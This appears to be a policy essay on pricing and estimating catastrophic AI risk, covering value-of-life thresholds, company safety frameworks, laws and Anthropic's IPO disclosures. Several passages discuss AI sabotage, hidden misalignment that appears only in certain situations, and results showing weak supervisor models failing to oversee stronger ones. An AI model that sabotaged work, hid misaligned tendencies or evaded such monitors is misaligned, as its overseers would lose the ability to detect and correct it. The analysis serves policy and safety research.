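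Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive, and he wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an opening note, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The 97% figure is the level of risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and he didn't call that level acceptable.

In a footnote, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, its simple model would rate a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people as better than no launch, if the survivors each got 1,400 years of life. Few people would agree to that, and those who refuse have a reason to distrust the same calculation when it describes a gamble.

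### Reactions to Bostrom

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the paper fairly neutrally in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026). He wrote that critics might compare a last-minute pause to catching a falling knife, since stopping slightly too early or too late could do great harm.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom was much angrier. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that Bostrom had left out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that the disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Haggstrom also doubted that people want what the model assumes. He thought most people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

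But his main complaint was that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He accepted that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposed a solid majority of the world's population instead.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that delay harms people too, and that nobody has asked those who are dying now whether they agree to wait. This reply has some force, but most people distinguish between failing to save someone and exposing them to a new danger. Consent also matters more because of Bostrom's own finding that old, ill and poor people would generally gain from an earlier launch, and young and comfortable people from a later one. If no date suits everyone, somebody has to decide whose interests prevail, and calculating average life expectancy doesn't give anyone the right to make that decision.

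Bostrom drew these reactions even though he put no price on life. He weighed lives against lives, a tragic trade-off, which people usually forgive more easily than a taboo one. Jones priced everyone's life and met a milder response. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum user called Impatient_Longtermist used his figures to argue for spending over a thousand times more on safety. Two papers and a few writers are little evidence, but Haggstrom, at least, was angry about imposing the risk rather than about calculating it.

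### Prices implied by thresholds

Some definitions of an AI disaster use both a number of deaths and a sum of money. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) AIRO, one level of harm is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which works out to $2.2 million per death. Other definitions described earlier give very different values per death.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage ÷ deaths |
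|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" harm in the MIT and Queensland study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| One level of harm in AIRO | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Imminent risk in Anthropic's draft bill | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Smaller disasters in FRI's expert panel, LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest. The second and fourth differ by a factor of 900, but both come from FRI, which surely doesn't believe that the value of a life differs that much between surveys.

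Most of these, like the draft bill's, are separate limits for deaths and damage, not prices. Suppose an AI system threatened to kill 30 people and do $500 million of damage. At $20 million a death, the total harm would be $1.1 billion, which passes the $1 billion limit. Under the draft bill as the press described it, the harm would reach neither limit, so the government could not block the system.

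AIRO is different because FRI describes the damage as "equivalent" to the deaths, so that forecasters can put different kinds of harm on one scale. Its $2.2 million figure is less than a quarter of the American VSL. A lower figure makes sense for a worldwide measure because the global average income is much lower than the American one. The climate panel also used a lower figure in 2001, about $1 million for every country.

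### What an insurance premium would measure

Insurance could in principle supply a price based on real money. To break even, an insurer must charge at least the expected payout. If a customer has a 1% chance each year of claiming $1 billion, the expected payout is $10 million a year, and the premium must also cover the insurer's costs and a margin for the risk of a very large claim.

Such a premium would reveal little about a catastrophe, because policies have limits. If an AI system did $220 billion of harm and its developer had $1 billion of cover, the insurer would pay less than half a per cent of the damage. The premium would depend on the chance of a $1 billion loss, and would be almost the same whether the worst case was ten or a thousand times larger. The risk of extinction would add nothing to the premium because nobody would be left to make a claim, which is also why a bet on extinction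 has no value.

AI also makes it harder for insurers to spread their risks. A house fire in one town doesn't usually start fires in others, so premiums from many homes can pay for the few that burn. But thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so one fault could affect them all on the same day. An insurer might refuse to cover such a fault simply because the claims could bankrupt it, so a refusal wouldn't show that the insurer thought the fault likely.

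### Why there has been less protest

Published reactions to Jones have mostly been calm, although pricing everyone's life at once might seem more offensive than the EPA's discount on older people's lives, which led to demonstrations in 2003. Gilson conceded that putting a price on a life "may seem morbid" before explaining that governments do it routinely.

Low visibility is part of the explanation. An economist's working paper reaches far fewer people than a government rule, and few readers will work through the equations. But the New York Times covered Jones's work in *An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I. Apocalypse?* (2025). DT Next, an Indian newspaper, also ran an article about it, which referred to his probabilities of extinction as "estimates, or guesstimates", questioning the evidence for the odds but not the $10 million. Bostrom's argument also reached a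 general audience, through an interview published as *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*.

The purpose of the price probably matters more. The EPA's critics objected to changes that made protection look less worthwhile. Jones uses the VSL in the spending paper to argue for more protection, and gives every American the same value. People who dislike pricing lives have little reason to campaign against a calculation that supports protecting them more.

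No government has adopted his figures either, so nobody has yet lost anything because of them. The angry response to Anthropic's draft bill suggests that this could change quickly. The bill's supposed price of $20 million a life was twice what federal agencies use, but it came from a company that wanted to limit when the government could stop its products.

Jones's 2023 paper would test public feeling better than his paper on spending. Both put a price on life, but some results in the 2023 paper would justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for economic growth. If a regulator cited that result when it approved a new AI model, people would have much the same reasons to protest as the older people who confronted the EPA in 2003, and they would have far more at stake.

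## What AI companies and regulators estimate, publish and leave out

The main safety policies, laws and official reports on AI don't state how likely a catastrophe is, so no official body has had to defend odds like the ones Jones used. Most of these documents instead describe what a dangerous model could do, or how much harm would count as catastrophic.

### Eight documents

The three leading American developers each have a safety policy. Anthropic reports on its risks every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), starting with its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) list dangerous abilities and the precautions each should trigger.

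The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, address catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence on AI safety for about thirty governments. Britain's National Risk Register covers all kinds of disasters.

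| Document | Does it ask anyone for a probability of AI catastrophe? | Does it publish one? | Does a decision depend on one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and risk reports | Staff sometimes make rough estimates of expected damage | No, only grades such as "very low" | No fixed limit; the estimates help staff choose which threats to study |
| OpenAI's framework | No | No | No, on capability levels |
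| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | No, on capability levels |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but words will do | Not required | Optional |
| SB 53 | No | Not required | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Not required | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | None of its own | No, it makes no policy recommendations |
| UK National Risk Register | Not for AI | Not for AI, though it does for pandemics and floods | Not for AI |

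The EU code comes closest to requiring a number. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may answer with a percentage range or a word such as "moderate". They must define their limits mainly by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They report to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The office could therefore hold probabilities that the public has never seen. The code goes further on dates by having developers estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest danger level they have reached so far, and it offers a probability distribution as one way to answer.

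California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material. Anthropic's draft federal bill used the same two harm thresholds. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also set no probability at which a risk became unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

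These laws resemble company policies partly because lawmakers borrowed from them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies and governments both leave out the odds, but the borrowing makes this weaker evidence than it seems that each independently decided the odds were useless.

The International AI Safety Report describes experts' disagreement in words rather than probabilities. In the first edition, published in January 2025, Bengio's team reported that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. According to Scribner, the report had concluded by 2026 that current systems can't cause such a loss of control. That finding is useful, but it doesn't help a minister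 who has to plan for 2030.

Britain's risk register shows that a government can publish rough odds of disasters. The 2023 edition sorted them into five bands of likelihood, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%. It put the chance of a severe pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%, and described a worst case of up to 840,000 British deaths. Officials left AI off this scale because they classed it as a "chronic" risk, one that does damage continuously, rather than a single event. That classification is reasonable for lost jobs or false information, but not for an AI-assisted epidemic, which would be as sudden as any other epidemic.

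### How a capability threshold avoids the odds

Companies that use capability thresholds test what a model can do now instead of estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. For example, staff check whether it can do something that would make an epidemic easier to cause, and add safeguards if it can.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds, to design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as Covid-19. OpenAI sorts abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement into "High" and "Critical" levels. It watches for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

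Companies act on these thresholds. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to a new agent, although it had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing another release because it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability. The main advantage of this approach is that a company can take precautions without first agreeing on a probability, as OpenAI did in both cases.

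A threshold can even be numerical without being a probability. One of Anthropic's concerns the speed of AI progress. Suppose that developers normally increase their computing power threefold in a year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain in all. The threshold is twice that rate, meaning two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold

Staff can argue about whether they measured an 81-fold gain correctly, but they don't have to forecast what people or AI systems will do with it.

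But the odds of a catastrophe depend on more than the model's abilities. Suppose that 20 groups a year want to release a dangerous germ, that one in ten gets past the model's filters, and that the model's help raises each of those groups' chance of success by one percentage point. The model then causes this many extra attacks a year:

20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02

That is one every 50 years. If 200 groups try, it becomes one every five years, even though the model is no more capable. (The figures are invented.) A capability test measures only the last of the three numbers. Whoever sets the threshold has to make assumptions about the other two, and readers can't check them unless the company writes them down.

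Companies also have to decide when their safeguards are good enough. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was still "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Google DeepMind (2025) described making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to the newsletter *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), these still rely on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

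Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe won't become significantly more likely, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an argument is strong enough. As GovAI explains, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has presented the full set of safeguards as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

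The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic has already reworded its threshold for new weapons. The February version covered any model that could significantly help to make weapons far worse than Covid-19. The July version is stricter in that it includes weapons only as bad as Covid-19, but it applies only to models that can replace scarce experts. Readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic now tolerates more risk or less. They could tell if the limit were a number, although a company could change that too.

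### What "very low" leaves open

In its February report, Anthropic went beyond listing thresholds and graded the risk from its own models. It rated the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible", and gave the same grade to the risk of its models helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It did not give a probability range for any of these grades.

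Two people can agree with such a grade and still want opposite decisions. Suppose that delaying a model for more testing would halve its chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, but would also postpone medical uses that would have saved 500 lives. One reader takes "very low" to mean 1 in 100, and another takes it to mean 1 in 100,000. The expected number of lives that the delay would save from the epidemic is:

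½ × 1/100 × 1,000,000 = 5,000

½ × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 5

The first reader would delay the model and the second would release it. Either would change their decision if they thought the risk was on the other side of 1 in 1,000, the point at which a delay prevents as many deaths as it causes. Anthropic could therefore settle their disagreement by saying whether it thinks the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000, without claiming to know it any more precisely.

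People differ widely in the odds they attach to verbal descriptions of risk. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) addresses this problem by publishing a scale on which "very unlikely" means at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. AI developers could do the same, but they would need much finer divisions at low probabilities, since a 1% chance of a million deaths is not a small risk.

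"Very low" also doesn't stand for one fixed level of risk. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage from its model Claude Opus 4. In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, "very low, but higher than for previous models". That wording could describe an increase of a tenth or a tenfold increase. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a report on two newer models because it described their alignment risk as "low", while the main text described it as "very low". By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

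The August change is hard to interpret because the grade combines the size of the risk with Anthropic's confidence in its own assessment. According to Axios, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But thezvi reports that Anthropic thought its argument supported "very low" and chose "low" because it had become less certain. A range would have distinguished these reasons, since the whole range would have moved up if Anthropic had come to believe that models were more dangerous, and widened if it had only become less sure.

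The August report has a formula behind its grade. For each kind of misalignment, such as a hidden tendency that appears only in certain situations, the risk is:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's report gives likelihoods in words rather than numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post, traces how the report's claim that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four smaller claims, each supported by further claims. The report also says that harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Readers can't combine the two likelihoods without assigning numbers to them. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 0.01%, the chance is 0.004%, a hundred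 times smaller.

Publishing numbers wouldn't resolve the more serious criticisms, though. The blogger thezvi accepted the formula as true by definition but doubted that anyone could measure its parts. When Anthropic argued that it had dealt with eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, thezvi replied that this was weak evidence about dangers nobody had listed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of one part of the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its estimate of "very low", and a percentage based on the same reasoning would have been no better supported.

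A percentage would also have been wrong if the company was mistaken about its own safeguards. In August, the company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months for some contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any calculation that assumed working filters would have left this out. The disclosure is valuable because outsiders could use records like this to estimate how often safeguards fail, as the nuclear regulator did with incident reports.

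### A cost-benefit test without figures

In February, Anthropic also concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It argued that the risks were low and that, by staying among the leading developers, it could make its models more useful to scientists and charities, develop safety practices for other companies to copy, and tell governments what the technology can do.

The EPA makes the same kind of judgement before it approves a rule, but the company gave no figures for the risks or the benefits. An outsider can't tell how large the risk would have to be for the company to fail its test, or by how much the benefits outweighed it. A company can easily pass such a test, especially if it judges the result itself and would lose its business by failing.

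The report also lists a risk that could be larger than the others. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help its competitors build similar ones sooner, with weaker safeguards. Anthropic called this effect "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and treated it as a caveat to its conclusion. Including the caveat is more honest than leaving it out, but readers can't tell how much it affected the conclusion. It's also unclear whether the effect is harmful. Anthropic pointed out that faster progress might help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian governments, while leaving less time for safety research.

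According to a footnote in its report, Anthropic's staff sometimes make rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which dangers to concentrate on, and at other times reason informally. An estimate of expected damage requires a probability, so staff have at least sometimes written down or assumed figures that the report omits. The footnote gives no indication of how good those figures are, and they may be too crude to be worth publishing.

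In its main discussion of sabotage, Anthropic gives only relative odds. It says it is most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50%. If the starting likelihood is 1%, a 50% increase adds 5 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 100,000, the same increase adds 5 in a million. The ratio is enough to compare threats, which is how Anthropic used it, but it can't show whether any of them is acceptable.

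### Proposals for numerical limits

A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. One example in "Risk thresholds for frontier AI", a 2024 paper by AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of criminals doing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The researchers think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. As a compromise, they recommend choosing the risk threshold first, using it to work out capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those.

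The example of the 20 groups illustrates how this could work. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may cause no more than one extra attack in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. The share of groups that the filters may let through is then:

0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.5%

The filters in the example let through 10% and would have to let through only 0.5%, which the developer could test. It would also have to publish its guess that 20 groups a year would try, which intelligence agencies or outside experts could then dispute. Publishing even a poor guess is better than leaving it hidden inside a threshold.

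The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a much simpler limit, under which developers would have to show that the yearly chance of their systems causing human extinction is no higher than about one in 100 million. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of 80 lives a year. The limit on each person's risk is about sixty times stricter than the American nuclear regulator's goal for people living beside a reactor. The stricter limit makes sense if losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same number of people one at a time. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade implies an average yearly risk of at least 1%, a million times Russell's limit.

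No developer could show from its record that it meets this limit. To be 95% sure that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million years without a catastrophe. It would instead have to rely on a theory of how the system works, and no one has a good enough theory. Russell accepts this, because he wants developers to prove safety before they build, as the makers of reactors and aircraft must. His position is coherent, but for now the limit would act as a ban. A limit of one in a million would have the same effect, since developers can't demonstrate that either. Until someone can calculate the risk, the exact number matters little, and the main dispute is over who should bear the burden of proof.

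In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that AI companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. He named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who told the writer Pearl Buck that the scientists preparing the first atomic bomb went ahead because they had put the odds of setting fire to the atmosphere at slightly less than three in a million. Tegmark hopes that if several companies reached similar estimates, governments would have the political will to agree on safety rules.

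He and three students took a first step in "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight". They used four games to test a common plan for controlling advanced AI, in which a weaker but trusted model supervises a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. When the stronger model was rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the stronger player is normally expected to win about ten games in eleven, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in the other three.

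These results are a good reason not to rely on that plan alone, but they are a poor estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because a supervisor could lose a game without losing control of the world, and companies would also use other safeguards. Agreement between several companies' figures would also prove little if they were based on the same games. The story behind the name is another reason for caution, because Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical work, later said that Compton had misunderstood and that the physicists had shown such a fire to be impossible.

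Under all three proposals, the people with the most information also have the most to gain from a low estimate. A company that knows its limit will be tempted to choose assumptions that keep its estimate just below that limit. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators, not companies, should ultimately set risk thresholds. That would make the limit more legitimate, but the regulator would still depend on the company for most of the evidence.

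### The share filing and the staff's percentages

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to describe its risks to investors, because American companies must warn them in advance about anything important that could lose them money. In the week of Hubinger's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how lawyers would handle extinction, and included a mock warning that Anthropic's products might cause the collapse of civilisation.

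In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A month earlier, The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, had reported the same phrase from a draft. The risk section filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, by the count in Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It contained almost 70,000 words and was more than four times as long as Meta's had been, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

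| | Prospectus | Staff in public |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | AI kills all humans (Hubinger); AI destroys humanity, as Nolan describes Dario Amodei's estimate |
| How likely | No probability in the passages that Ortutay, Nolan and Mills quote | Above 10% within a decade (Hubinger); 10% to 25% (Amodei) |
| Who would suffer | Humanity, and also shareholders | Everyone |
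| Whose view it is | The company's | The speaker's own |

Much of the filing describes danger as a risk to the business. Anthropic wrote that if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" could become more likely and hurt the business. The State of AI, a commentary site, had predicted such wording, arguing that securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial. The prediction was only partly right, because Anthropic also stated the danger to humanity plainly.

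The missing percentage is weak evidence that the company was hiding something. Companies seldom give odds for any of the risks they list, including lawsuits and the loss of key employees. Investors would also have little use for the odds of extinction, because no choice of shares would protect them from it. The chance of a smaller disaster matters more to them. Anthropic warned them that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover one, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned.

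The gap between the risk reports and the staff's percentages looks more troubling. A company that grades the risk from its models as "low" employs people who put the chance of extinction above 10%. But the two judgements are about different things. The risk reports cover the models that Anthropic has now, while Hubinger was talking about all AI, including systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose that the risk this year is 1 in 10,000, which many people would call very low, and that it doubles every year. Over ten years the yearly risks add up to:

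0.01% × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.2%

The total is about 10%, after adjusting for the fact that humanity can go extinct only once. Someone could therefore accept both Anthropic's grade and Hubinger's number. Connecting the two would require a forecast of how the risk will grow as models improve, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The blogger thezvi thought future reports should include one.

### Reasons for leaving the numbers out

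AI companies and regulators might withhold a number because of moral offence, doubt about the method, fear of lawsuits, or business or political interest. The documents best support doubt about the method, but only for Anthropic and only in part.

In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for arguments instead of fixed tests. This doubt about method would apply even more strongly to a probability of catastrophe, but the company was explaining why it doesn't specify its tests, not why it grades risks in words. It also called the effect of speeding up its competitors difficult to quantify, but that is only one risk. If doubt about method were the whole reason for grading risks in words, we would expect Anthropic to publish wide ranges, such as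 "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000", and it hasn't published any.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not clearly explained why they use capability levels without stating a probability. They may share Anthropic's doubts, or they may have built on earlier policies of the same kind.

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for companies to omit probabilities, and SB 53 may add to it. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and after a disaster a lawyer could attack "1 in 100,000" more easily than "low". However, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and none of these companies has named legal danger as its reason for omitting a probability. The nonprofits' lawsuit in November also quoted an Anthropic share filing that gave no odds, so leaving them out offers limited protection.

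Companies and laws also define "catastrophe" differently. Anthropic uses the word for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53 applies to an incident that kills 51 people. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate compliance document explaining how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's own safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently. A percentage that is correct under one definition would be badly wrong under another. This is a good reason to state the definition beside the number, but not to omit the number.

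Anthropic told investors in writing that its technology might threaten humanity, so the commercial motive of keeping quiet about dangers that might frighten customers fits it poorly. Commercial interest could still explain why a company prefers vague limits. Phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize" leave room to release a model that a strict number would block, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic stressed the need to keep releasing new models to stay competitive. No company has admitted to this motive, and vague limits would be just as natural for a company that didn't know where to draw the line.

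None of the companies or governments has mentioned moral offence as a reason for not publishing estimates. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, Anthropic expected to list public hostility to AI as a key risk, but the targets of that hostility are AI and its data centres, not estimates of its risk. Britain publishes the odds of a pandemic, which also suggests that officials don't object to putting a figure on mass death. They can draw on past pandemics, which again suggests that the main difference from AI is the evidence available.

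Anthropic's rules would give outsiders only limited help in finding out more. When the company removes something from a public risk report, it must disclose the removal and try to give a brief reason, such as protecting trade secrets, privacy or public safety. It may share the full version with outside reviewers, who can object to the cuts. But these rules cover only what staff put in the report, so if their rough estimates of expected damage stay in a spreadsheet, the company doesn't have to disclose that it left them out.
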